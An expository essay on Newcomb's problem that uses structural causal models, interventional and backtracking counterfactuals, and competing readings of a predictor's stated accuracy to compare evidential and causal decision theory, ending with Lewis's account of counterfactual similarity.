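# Counterfactual reasoning and causal models when a predictor's accuracy is stipulated

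## Newcomb's problem, causal graphs and two kinds of counterfactual

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. A very reliable predictor forecasts which of two options an agent will pick and acts on that forecast, and then the agent picks. The choice comes too late to cause the forecast, yet the two nearly always agree. Philosophers have argued since 1969 over what a rational agent would do. Much of the argument is about whether the forecast would have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise. This is a counterfactual question, one about what would have happened if things had gone differently. Causal models, which statisticians and computer scientists use to reason about cause and effect, allow two exact readings of it.

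William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, devised the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick worked on it in his dissertation and published it in 1969 in the essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". So much debate followed that a writer in the *Journal of Philosophy* spoke of "Newcombmania".

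### Two boxes, two arguments

Nozick imagines a being in whose predictions the agent has enormous confidence. Craig's *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) restates a version in which the being has never been wrong about the agent's choices. The agent may take both of two boxes or only the second. The first box holds $1,000. The being put $1,000,000 in the second if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both or would randomise, for instance by tossing a coin. The rule about randomising closes off an obvious way of spoiling the prediction. The agent knows all of this.

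Both boxes were opaque in Nozick's 1969 version of the problem. Later writers usually make the $1,000 box transparent, so "the opaque box" means the one that may hold the million. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) do this in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* and point out that it makes the problem easier to explain without changing its structure. Neal (2026) provides a compact notation in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. A1 is one-boxing (taking only the opaque box) and A2 is two-boxing (taking both). S1 means that the predictor foresaw one-boxing and filled the opaque box, and S2 that it foresaw two-boxing and left the box empty.

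| | S1: opaque box holds $1,000,000 | S2: opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| A1: one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A2: two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. If the agent takes both boxes, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it, and the agent goes home with $1,000. If the agent takes only the opaque box, the predictor almost certainly foresaw that too, and the agent goes home with a million. Nozick put no figure on "almost certainly". Schmidtz and Wright chose 90 per cent, as Craig had done. Suppose instead that the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, and take this to mean its conditional accuracy, the probability that the prediction is right given the act that the agent actually performs: P(S1|A1) = P(S2|A2) = 0.99. (The phrase has rival readings, and the choice among them turns out to matter.) Weighting each payoff by its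 probability given the act yields:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing can have the higher expected value even when the predictor is far less than 99 per cent accurate. With conditional accuracy r, one-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × r and two-boxing of $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r. The two are equal at r = 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than a fair coin is enough. The threshold is close to one half because the guaranteed $1,000 is small compared with the million. Many readers of *Scientific American* worked out the same figure after Martin Gardner set them the puzzle in 1973. Gardner printed Nozick's response to their letters the following year in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

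The calculation treats each extra dollar as equally valuable. One correspondent, the political scientist William Riker, proposed that one-boxers and two-boxers value money differently. Nozick doubted this, since two people can agree about every ordinary gamble for money and still disagree about Newcomb's problem. Neal suggests adjusting the dollar amounts until their values to the agent are in the right proportions, which leaves the puzzle intact.

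The argument for two-boxing is based on the contents of the boxes, not the predictor's record. The million is either already in the opaque box or not, and nothing the agent does now will change that. If it is there, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 either way. Decision theorists say that such an act *dominates* its rival, and the dominance principle is the rule that an agent should perform the dominant act.

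Craig reports details that Nozick added to strengthen both arguments. The argument for taking one box is strengthened by supposing that everyone who has taken only the opaque box got the million, while everyone who followed the dominance argument and took both got $1,000. A bystander could then sensibly give long odds that the next person to take both will also get only $1,000. To strengthen the argument for taking both, Nozick supposes that the opaque box has a glass back and that a friend sitting behind it can see whether the money is there. Whatever the friend sees, she hopes the agent will take both boxes, and the agent knows this.

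The table alone cannot settle the matter, partly because, as Schmidtz and Wright explain, there are two ways to draw it. The columns above sort the possibilities by what the predictor predicted, but they could equally sort them by whether the predictor was right. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the predictor was right and nothing if it was wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if it was right and $1,001,000 if it was wrong. In this version, neither act dominates, and the probabilities of the columns (0.99 and 0.01) are the same whichever act the agent performs. In the original table, two-boxing dominates, but the probability of each column changes with the act.

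That suggests using dominance only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and otherwise using expected value with conditional probabilities. Many of Gardner's correspondents proposed this rule. Nozick had formulated it in 1969 and rejected it because of an example. A man knows that his father was either S, who died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, or T, who did not. The gene for the disease also produces a bent for scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. But choosing the academic career would be evidence that S was his father, and therefore that he will die young, so he takes up baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice of career has no influence on who the father was. For Nozick, then, the use of dominance depends on whether the acts *influence* the states, not on whether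 they change the agent's estimate of the states.

Nozick did not think the example settled the argument. Whatever makes one case clear and another hard might also be a reason to decide them differently, so he thought anyone who offers a parallel must also explain why one case is clearer than the other. He asked the same of one-boxers who wrote that the problem is equivalent to one in which the agent chooses first, in the open. Unlike Nozick, most of the first 148 readers who wrote in to resolve the paradox favoured one box. There were 89 of them, while 37 favoured two boxes, five recommended some form of cheating, and 17 thought the conditions impossible or contradictory.

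Decision theorists have since matched each of the two arguments with a general rule. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by expected value conditional on the act, which gives the figures of $990,000 and $11,000. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed this method a few years before Nozick's essay. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the expected value of what they would cause. If the agent assigns probability p to the opaque box being full, and neither act can change its contents, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

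### Causal graphs, equations and interventions

Causal models define the phrase "what they would bring about". A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, without loops. A graph alone is little more than a sketch, and Sjölander (2026) makes this point in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* about much of the decision theory that relies on such graphs. A *structural causal model* adds an equation for each variable and a probability distribution over the factors that the model leaves out.

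A winter commute shows how this works. Snow delays the bus. It also slows the passenger's walk at the other end, and a late bus makes the passenger late. The graph therefore has three arrows: from Snow to Bus, from Snow to Arrival and from Bus to Arrival. Measure snow in centimetres above or below the seasonal average, and the other two in minutes after the usual time. The equations can then be the ones that von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, use for three abstract variables:

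- Snow := e₁
- Bus := Snow + e₂
- Arrival := Snow + Bus + e₃

The sign ":=" shows the direction of causation. More snow makes the bus later, but not the reverse, so the equation cannot be rearranged. The letters e₁, e₂ and e₃ are *error terms*, which stand for everything else that affects each variable, such as the weather system, the driver's mood and the passenger's pace. Modellers assume that the error terms are independent. If an unmodelled factor, such as a burst water main, affects both the bus and the passenger, the usual remedy, which Sjölander describes, is to add it to the graph as a variable with arrows to both. In this example each error term follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The equations determine every other variable from the error terms, so the distribution over the error terms yields a distribution over everything in the model.

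An *intervention* sets a variable from outside the model. The modeller replaces that variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. In the graph, this cuts the arrows that lead into the variable and keeps those that lead out of it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this framework, do(Bus = 3) is the intervention that makes the bus three minutes late.

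Seeing a late bus and making a bus late support different conclusions. Suppose someone at the stop sees the bus come in three minutes late. On average, half of that lateness comes from snow, so the observer should expect 1.5 centimetres more snow than the seasonal average, and should expect the passenger to arrive 4.5 minutes late. If the depot manager instead holds the bus until it is exactly three minutes late, for reasons unrelated to snow, the delay carries no information about snowfall. Expected snowfall stays at the seasonal average, and the passenger should arrive three minutes late. The observer's estimate is based on P(Arrival | Bus = 3), while the manager's should be based on P(Arrival | do(Bus = 3)).

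Sjölander defines an EDT agent as one who picks the act *a* with the highest expected utility given A = *a*, and a CDT agent as one who picks the act with the highest expected utility under an intervention that sets A to *a*. He adds that the expectations should come from the agent's own model of the situation, which may be wrong.

### Two ways to read "if it had been otherwise"

The questions so far have been about a bus in general, but a counterfactual is about one particular morning on which certain things actually happened. Suppose there was one centimetre of extra snow, the bus was two minutes late, and the passenger arrived two minutes late. How late would she have been if the bus had been three minutes late?

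On the *interventional* reading, the answer takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Work out the error terms from the facts. The snow gives e₁ = 1. The bus was one minute later than the snow explains, so e₂ = 1. The passenger arrived a minute earlier than snow and bus together would have had her arrive, so e₃ = −1; perhaps she walked briskly.
2. Replace the equation for the bus with Bus := 3.
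3. Run the altered model with the same error terms. The snow is still one centimetre, and Arrival = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

The passenger would have been three minutes late. The change alters only the effects of the bus's lateness and leaves its causes as they were. The philosopher David Lewis anticipated Pearl's procedure with an account in which a small miracle brings about the counterfactual event while the past stays the same.

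On the *backtracking* reading, no equation changes. The bus's lateness still depends on its usual causes, so if it had been three minutes late, something earlier must have been different. The driver might have been slower (e₂ = 2), with the snow as it was; the passenger would then have been three minutes late, as on the interventional reading. Or there might have been two centimetres of extra snow instead of one, which would have slowed her walk as well as the bus, giving Arrival = 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. If the change came half from the snow and half from the driver, she would have been 3.5 minutes late. The equations and the facts of the morning do not settle which of these answers to give. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prefer counterfactual conditions that are close to the actual ones, but applying that preference requires a decision about what counts as close.

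English allows both readings. A dispatcher trying to work out what went wrong could naturally say, "If the bus had been later, there would have been more snow," but it would be odd to say this to the depot manager who is deciding whether to hold the bus. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think the two kinds of counterfactual serve different purposes and do not present theirs as a replacement for Pearl's.

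Newcomb's problem has the same ambiguity. A one-boxer who has just found the million may wonder what would have happened if she had taken both boxes. On the interventional reading, her earlier state of mind and the prediction stay the same, so she would have had $1,001,000. On the backtracking reading, she might have had to be a different sort of person beforehand, in which case the predictor would probably have noticed and left out the million.

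### One story, two causal models

To put numbers on this, we need a mechanism. In the letter that Gardner printed, Nozick suggests imagining the being as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains before making his predictions. This suggests a graph with a common cause. Let D be the agent's disposition, the state that the predictor examines and that later leads to the choice. Arrows run from D to the choice A and from D to the prediction S, but no arrow joins A and S. In this model, half of all agents are disposed to one-box and half to two-box.

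The predictor is right 99 times in 100, so something must go wrong the remaining time, and it can go wrong at either arrow.

In the *predictor-error model*, agents always act on their dispositions, but the predictor sometimes misreads those dispositions. The equation for the choice is A := D. The prediction S matches D with probability 0.99 and is the opposite otherwise, depending on an error term that is independent of D.

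In the *choice-error model*, the predictor reads dispositions perfectly, but agents sometimes act against them. So S := D, and A matches D with probability 0.99. An agent might change their mind at the last minute or reach for the wrong box.

Each combination of choice and prediction has the same probability in both models, though it comes about in a different way:

| Choice and prediction | How it arises in the predictor-error model | How it arises in the choice-error model | Probability |
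|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and S1 | One-boxing disposition, read correctly | One-boxing disposition, acted on | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 |
| A1 and S2 | One-boxing disposition, misread | Two-boxing disposition, not acted on | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 |
| A2 and S1 | Two-boxing disposition, misread | One-boxing disposition, not acted on | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 |
| A2 and S2 | Two-boxing disposition, read correctly | Two-boxing disposition, acted on | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 |

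Five agents in every thousand take only the opaque box and find it empty. In the predictor-error model, these agents were disposed to take one box and the predictor got them wrong. In the choice-error model, they were disposed to take both boxes and the predictor detected this correctly, but they then took only the opaque box. An observer who knew only the agents' choices and the predictor's forecasts could not tell which of these had happened, however many agents were observed.

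## What a stated accuracy leaves open

In both versions of the running example, anyone who keeps a record of choices and predictions will find the predictor 99 per cent accurate, however they do the sum. This is a side effect of the even split between dispositions. In a population where one-boxers are rare, "99 per cent accurate" can refer to at least four different quantities, and they can lie very far apart:

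- *Overall accuracy* is the share of all predictions that are right, P(A1 and S1) + P(A2 and S2).
- *Conditional accuracy*, as before, is P(S1|A1) for one-boxers and P(S2|A2) for two-boxers.
- *Forecast reliability* is the probability that a forecast comes true: P(A1|S1) and P(A2|S2).
- *Interventional accuracy* is the probability that the prediction would be right if something outside the model set the act: P(S1|do(A1)) and P(S2|do(A2)).

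Doctors have to distinguish conditional accuracy from forecast reliability when they use a test for a rare disease. The test may detect 99 per cent of the people who are ill, yet most of the positive results may come from healthy people, because there are so many more of them. Interventional accuracy differs from both because it depends on the causal graph, so it cannot be determined from a record of choices and predictions alone. It is only 50 per cent in both versions of the running example, because neither has an arrow from the choice to the prediction.

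Writers on Newcomb's problem stipulate different kinds of accuracy. Schmidtz and Wright use conditional accuracy, because they set the problem out in Jeffrey's framework, which lists the probability of each state given each act. The Alignment Forum's introductory page, *Newcomb's Problem*, supposes that the predictor has run 67 earlier experiments without a mistake, which describes its overall accuracy but doesn't break it down by act.

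Evidential decision theory (EDT) depends on the predictor's accuracy for each choice, which overall accuracy doesn't determine. Suppose 99 people in 100 take both boxes, and a predictor forecasts two-boxing every time. Its overall accuracy is 99 per cent, but it never puts the million in the box, so one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000. An evidential decision theorist who learns the accuracy for each choice will take both boxes.

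### Levi's objection

Isaac Levi based an objection on this gap in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975). According to Neal, Levi takes a highly accurate predictor to be one whose overall accuracy is close to 1. That does not guarantee high conditional accuracy when one act is much more common than the other. Levi therefore concludes that Newcomb's problem, as usually told, has no determinate solution.

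The gap can open up even when both kinds of forecast are reliable. Suppose that each forecast comes true 90 per cent of the time, and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing only once in 10,000 cases. A million cases then divide as follows:

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 90 | 99,990 | 100,080 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 10 | 899,910 | 899,920 |
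| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Each forecast is 90 per cent reliable, so overall accuracy is also 90 per cent. But of the 100,080 people who take one box, only 90 find the million, so P(S1|A1) is about 0.0009. Of those who take both, 10 find it, so P(S1|A2) is about 0.00001.

For EDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × P(S1|A1), and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × P(S1|A2) plus the guaranteed $1,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing only when P(S1|A1) exceeds P(S1|A2) by more than 0.001. The earlier threshold of 0.5005 is the special case in which the predictor is equally accurate about both acts. Here the difference is only about 0.0009, so one-boxing is worth about $899 and two-boxing about $1,011, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

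The choice-error model can produce this predictor's figures without any strange mechanism, if one agent in 10,000 is disposed to take one box and agents act against their dispositions one time in ten. Nearly all the agents who take one box are then disposed to take two, so they find the box empty.

The running example shows more generally which quantity stays put when the population changes. Keep the 1 per cent error rate, and compare an even split of dispositions with a population in which only one agent in 100 has a one-boxing disposition:

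| Model | Share with a one-boxing disposition | Conditional accuracy for one-boxers | Reliability of a one-boxing forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor-error | 1 in 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Predictor-error | 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Choice-error | 1 in 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Choice-error | 1 in 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Overall accuracy is 99 per cent in every row. If the errors come from misreading dispositions, conditional accuracy holds when the population changes, but forecast reliability falls sharply. If they come from agents acting out of character, forecast reliability holds and conditional accuracy falls sharply.

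Neal replies to Levi that it is natural to require high conditional accuracy for both acts, since this measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people take one box or two. This removes the ambiguity, and anyone who poses the problem is free to say which quantity they mean. But the choice-error model meets the requirement exactly only when dispositions split evenly, so in most populations a predictor who reads every disposition perfectly would fail Neal's test.

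### Two players and one joint distribution

Suppose the 99 per cent is conditional accuracy. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) argues that the problem is still incomplete. On this view, an agent who decides what to do sets part of the joint distribution of choice and prediction, and the usual story leaves it unclear which part.

There are two ways to factorise that distribution:

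- P(A, S) = P(A) × P(S|A)
- P(A, S) = P(S) × P(A|S)

Both factorizations hold for any joint distribution, so they are mathematically compatible. Wolpert and Benford turn them into two different games by assigning the factors to the players. They call the two interpreters Fearful and Realist.

Fearful uses P(A) × P(S|A). The predictor's skill fixes P(S|A), so the agent can choose only P(A). Let q be the probability that the agent one-boxes. With 99 per cent conditional accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 × q + $11,000 × (1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, so Fearful takes one box.

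Realist uses P(S) × P(A|S). The predictor has already acted, so it sets P(S). The agent sets P(A|S) without knowing the prediction, so she has to one-box with the same probability q whatever the prediction was. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, the expected payoff is $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − q). This is highest at q = 0 for any value of p, so Realist takes both boxes.

Each answer is right for its own game. The proof shows that nobody can play both at once:

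1. Let the predictor fix conditional accuracy at some r above one half, for both acts. Let the agent one-box with probability q.
2. The joint probabilities are then:

| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor foresaw one-boxing | r × q | (1 − r) × (1 − q) |
| Predictor foresaw two-boxing | (1 − r) × q | r × (1 − q) |

3. Realist needs the agent's choice to be independent of the prediction. The odds of one-boxing against two-boxing must therefore be the same in both rows: rq / [(1 − r)(1 − q)] = (1 − r)q / [r(1 − q)].
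4. If q is neither 0 nor 1, the terms in q cancel. That leaves r² = (1 − r)², which is true only at r = ½ and contradicts step 1. (At r = 1 the division fails, but then one row contains only one-boxers and the other only two-boxers, so the odds plainly differ.)

If r = 0.99 and an agent wants to one-box three times in four, she one-boxes 99.7 per cent of the time when the prediction is one-boxing and 2.9 per cent of the time when it is two-boxing. Her choices are therefore not independent of the prediction. If she instead one-boxes three times in four whatever the prediction, then P(S1|A1) equals P(S1) and P(S2|A2) equals P(S2). These add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed one half. As Wolpert and Benford put it, an agent with Realist's sort of freedom can change the predictor's accuracy.

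The proof does not cover the two options that Newcomb's problem offers, which are taking one box for certain (q = 1) and taking both for certain (q = 0). In each case the agent makes the same choice under either prediction, so no contradiction arises. Wolpert and Benford have a further argument for these cases. With a perfect predictor, settling on one-boxing makes P(S1) equal to 1, and settling on two-boxing makes it 0. With r = 0.99, the figures would be 0.99 and 0.01. At either accuracy, the agent's decision fixes P(S), a factor that Realist had assigned to the predictor.

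A longer version of *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* considers three hybrids of the two games that might capture the story better. Wolpert and Benford call a game *proper* if every combination of the players' strategies is consistent with exactly one joint distribution. The first hybrid lets both players use their strategies from either game. It is not proper, because some combinations are consistent with no joint distribution. The second, in which the agent sets P(A|S) and the predictor sets P(S|A), fails for the same reason, as the proof shows. In the third, the agent sets P(A) and the predictor sets P(S), with A and S independent, which is Realist's game again.

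Wolpert and Benford also call the predictor's accuracy a red herring. They mean that the two games conflict at any r above one half, not only when prediction is perfect. Accuracy still matters within Fearful's game, where one-boxing loses if r is too close to one half.

Wolpert and Benford's last result is that the mathematics does not require the prediction to come before the choice. The "predictor" could see the choice first and then fill the boxes accordingly. Fearful would then worry that the predictor can observe the choice, and Realist would have to believe that she can hide it completely. Wolpert and Benford think that reversing the order makes the conflict between the two sets of assumptions much starker.

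It also exposes a weakness in their approach, which gives the same analysis whether the predictor fills the boxes before or after the agent chooses. If the predictor fills them after watching the agent choose, the choice causes the contents, and CDT recommends taking one box, just as EDT does. Nozick's version rules this out because the predictor fills the boxes before the choice, a difference that matters a great deal to two-boxers.

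### Does two-boxing require independence?

A later article in the philosophy journal *Synthese* accepts the diagnosis and revises the proof. Li and Zenker, in *Newcomb’s problem isn’t a choice dilemma*, argue that the original statement of the problem lacks causal information, and that adding it leaves a single rational choice. They describe their revision as a crucial correction. It drops the algebra in r and sets the two factorisations equal:

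P(A) × P(S|A) = P(S) × P(A|S)

Rearranging this shows that P(S|A) = P(S) exactly when P(A|S) = P(A), so if the choice is independent of the prediction, the prediction is also independent of the choice. Li and Zenker's two-boxer holds that the choice is independent of the prediction, while their one-boxer holds that the predictor is very accurate, so that P(S|A) differs from P(S). These positions contradict each other.

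The algebra is correct, and it is more general than the version with r because it also covers a predictor who foresees one act better than the other. It keeps the exception for an agent who is certain what she will do. If she is sure to take one box, P(S1|A1) and P(S1) can both be 0.99, so the predictor is accurate even though prediction and choice are independent.

Li and Zenker infer the premise P(A|S) = P(A) for the two-boxer from her belief that the choice and the prediction are causally independent, but causal independence does not imply probabilistic independence. In the running example, neither the choice nor the prediction causes the other, yet P(A1) is 0.5 and P(A1|S1) is 0.99, because the agent's disposition causes both.

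Neal makes essentially this reply to Wolpert and Benford. He argues that their independence reading discards the defining feature of the problem, that the predictor has some skill. A two-boxer doesn't need to discard it, because she can agree that her choice is strong evidence about the prediction and still leave that evidence out when she compares her options.

Neal cites David Lewis's version of CDT, which weights the possible payoffs by the agent's unconditional credence in each *dependency hypothesis*, not her credence conditional on the act. A dependency hypothesis is a complete hypothesis about how outcomes depend causally on her acts. Two matter in Newcomb's problem: the opaque box is full whatever she does, or it is empty whatever she does. In the running example, the predictor's conditional accuracy is 99 per cent, but her unconditional credence in each hypothesis is 0.5, so one-boxing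 is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

This seems right, and it undercuts the claim that one-boxers and two-boxers must be playing different games. They can agree on every joint probability and still disagree about which probabilities should guide a choice. That dispute is about rationality, so more detail about the joint distribution would not settle it.

Wolpert and Benford do raise a real question, though. Suppose every two-boxer in the running example switched to one-boxing. If P(S|A) stays constant, the share of full boxes rises from 50 to 99 per cent. If P(S) stays constant, half of all agents now find nothing, and the predictor's accuracy falls to 50 per cent. The original joint distribution is compatible with both. Which one stays constant depends on how the switch comes about. A book that converts people a year before they meet the predictor would change the dispositions that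 the predictor reads, but a friend who persuades them after the predictor has filled the boxes would not.

### From a track record to one agent

Even a precise statement of conditional accuracy describes agents in general, so the person facing the boxes has to decide whether it applies to her. Two of the thirteen conditions Neal lists for a genuine Newcomb problem deal with this step.

An outside observer who relies on objective evidence, such as the frequencies in past cases, should give the same probability R to a correct prediction whether the agent takes one box or two, so P(S1|A1) = P(S2|A2) = R.

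The other condition concerns the agent's own beliefs while she deliberates. Given either act *and everything else she knows*, her probability that the prediction is correct should still be R. Neal's examples of what else she might know include that she lives in Paris, has a headache, hated a course on decision theory, and feels initially inclined to take one box. He allows a small margin around R in both conditions, since no real predictor could meet them exactly.

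EDT depends on the condition about the agent's own beliefs more than the usual presentation suggests. Strictly, the theory ranks acts by expected value conditional on the act and all the agent's other information. The figures of $990,000 and $11,000 instead use the public accuracy rate, which is legitimate only if nothing the agent knows about herself would shift that rate. Neal notes that the philosopher Arif Ahmed states a similar requirement, that someone facing the problem has no evidence that sets her apart in any relevant way from everyone else who ever faces it.

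A track record is evidence for the outside observer's condition, but even there it has limits. A record of 67 correct predictions out of 67 is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with an error rate of up to about 4 per cent. If only five of the 67 people took one box, the error rate for one-boxers could be as high as 45 per cent. If none did, the record contains no direct evidence about one-boxers. Neal also requires that the participants include both one-boxers and two-boxers, because perfectly rational agents would all make the same choice and predicting them would take no skill.

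The predictor's record, however long, cannot establish the condition about the agent's own beliefs. If the predictor is right about 90 per cent of people, an agent with some unusual trait may reasonably wonder whether people like her are among the other 10 per cent. Neal observes that this is harder to believe when the predictor is right 99.99 per cent of the time, though he thinks accuracy that high would require simulating the agent's thoughts.

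This may be one reason to want a very accurate predictor. Nozick called it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and presumed that at 60 per cent accuracy everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts that everyone would, and notes that later writers have often accepted 90 or 95 per cent.

An inference from a predictor's record to a particular agent can fail, as a story about a game show illustrates. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) defend one-boxing in *The philosopher's paradox*. Neal discusses a vignette of theirs in which an oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants and is right 99 per cent of the time. A single parent takes one box and wins the million. Cassandra asks another contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her friends in the audience scoff at the parent's choice. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

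Neal argues that this is not a Newcomb problem for the student. She knows what Cassandra asked, and she can tell from her friends that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. For her, P(S1|A1) is close to zero regardless of Cassandra's record, and under EDT she should take the $1,000 too.

Neal then tries to repair the case by supposing that the student is new to the subject and doesn't know what other philosophy students think about the problem. If she regards herself as typical of them, her choice becomes evidence about what most of them would do, and so about what Cassandra predicted. But suppose she used to be a military intelligence officer. If former officers make up one philosophy student in 200, Cassandra could be wrong about every one of them and still be right about 99 per cent of philosophy students.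 Whether the published accuracy applies to her depends on whether she thinks her background matters, and she cannot learn whether it does from Cassandra's record for philosophy students as a whole.

Knowledge of one's own intentions can have the same effect. Neal imagines a version of the problem that does not penalise randomising, and in which everyone randomises. Half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart and forecasts the likelier act for each is right 80 per cent of the time about both acts, so an outside observer would see the stated accuracy. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. For her, the prediction is certain to be right if she takes one box and certain to be wrong if she takes both. The stated accuracy holds for her only in a weaker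 sense, in that her probability that the prediction is correct is 0.8 before she knows how her randomising will turn out.

The choice-error model has the same feature without any deliberate randomising. An agent who knows that she has a one-boxing disposition knows that the million is there, so EDT advises her to take both boxes. If she is only 90 per cent confident that she has that disposition, her probability of a correct prediction is 99.9 per cent if she one-boxes and 91.7 per cent if she two-boxes. Neal's condition fails, but EDT still recommends one box by a wide margin. She would have to be about 99.999 per cent sure of her disposition before EDT recommended taking both.

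## Two-boxing: counterfactuals as interventions

Two-boxers can accept all of these accuracy figures. On their view, the agent should compare what would happen if she took one box with what would happen if she took both, holding the past fixed. The opaque box then has the same contents in both cases, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

### The probability of a counterfactual

The philosophers Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, turned this into an exact rule. Someone who weighs a major decision, Gibbard and Harper observe, asks of each act what would happen if she performed it. Their rule therefore weights each possible result by the probability of a counterfactual. Write A □→ S for "if I did A, S would hold". The value of an act is then:

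U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × V(A & S)

The sum runs over the possible states S, and V(A & S) is how much the agent values doing A in state S. EDT uses the same sum with P(S|A) in place of P(A □→ S). The two probabilities usually agree. For example, watering a dry plant makes it more likely to survive, and learning that someone watered it is a reason to expect that it will. The probabilities differ when an act is a sign of something it does not influence.

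In Newcomb's problem, "if I took one box, the million would be there" and "if I took both boxes, the million would be there" are each true exactly when the million is already there. Both counterfactuals therefore have probability P(S1), the probability that the million is there, and the acts differ only by the $1,000. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, prove that this difference is exactly $1,000 for every agent, even one who is nearly certain that the box is full or nearly certain that it is empty.

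The formula gives this result only if the counterfactual holds the past fixed. A blog post, *An argument against some causal decision theories*, describes a person who wants to go for a walk, but only if it isn't raining. It is raining heavily. Suppose she never walks in the rain. In one sense, if she went for a walk, the weather would be dry, and Gibbard and Harper's formula would then recommend going out. On the other reading, the weather would stay as it is and she would get wet, so the formula gives the sensible advice to stay in.

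### Why ordinary counterfactuals do not run backwards

A defender of the formula should be able to explain why the sensible reading is the normal one. Lewis (1979) attempts this in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, starting with an example. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel. So if he asked today, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him after all.

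Lewis accepts both conclusions, but in different contexts. Counterfactuals are vague, and context settles how to make them precise. By default, people keep the past as it was and suppose that the usual causes failed to have their usual effect. In this case, they suppose that Jim overcame his pride and asked despite the quarrel. Lewis calls this the "standard resolution". The backtracking reading needs special encouragement, and English often marks it with a clumsier construction, "there *would have to have been* no quarrel". Once the encouragement stops, people return to the standard resolution. Asked whether Jim loses anything through his pride, they answer that he doesn't, since Jack would refuse him anyway.

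One could write the default into the meaning of counterfactuals. To evaluate a counterfactual, we would keep the actual past until shortly before the supposed event, make the smallest change that lets the event happen, and then let the laws of nature run. The change has to begin slightly before the event. If someone had struck a match that was in fact lying a foot from the matchbox, the match must already have been moving, or it would have crossed the gap instantly. Starting the change early doesn't weaken the case for two-boxing when the predictor acted yesterday, but it might if the predictor filled the box a split second before the agent reached for it.

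Lewis thought such a rule worked well for ordinary cases but was too rigid, because it rules out time travel and precognition. It also doesn't cover suppositions about no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails". He preferred a general analysis in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but without C.

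The philosopher Kit Fine had raised a problem case for this analysis. If President Nixon had pressed a button wired to a faultless system for launching nuclear missiles, there would surely have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where the signal mysteriously fails in the wire looks far more like the actual, peaceful world than one destroyed by war, so the analysis seems to imply that there would have been no war.

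Lewis replied that everyday judgements of similarity are the wrong ones to use, and he worked out the right ones by comparing four worlds in which Nixon presses the button. He assumed for the sake of argument that the laws of nature are deterministic. He used "miracle" to mean an event that breaks the laws of the actual world.

| World | What happens |
|---|---|
| w1 | The world matches the actual one until a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, a tiny miracle. He presses the button and war follows. |
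| w2 | There is no miracle, so the whole past differs from the actual past. |
| w3 | A second tiny miracle stops the signal. There is no war, but Nixon's fingerprint is on the button and the click is on tape. |
| w4 | A huge and varied miracle stops the signal and removes every trace, so that this world matches the actual one again for ever. |

The counterfactual about the war comes out true only if w1 is the most similar to the actual world. Lewis therefore ranked the respects of similarity in this order:

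1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law. This excludes w4.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which the facts match exactly. This excludes w2.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law. This excludes w3, which has one more than w1.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that people care about greatly. The peace in w3 therefore does not save it.

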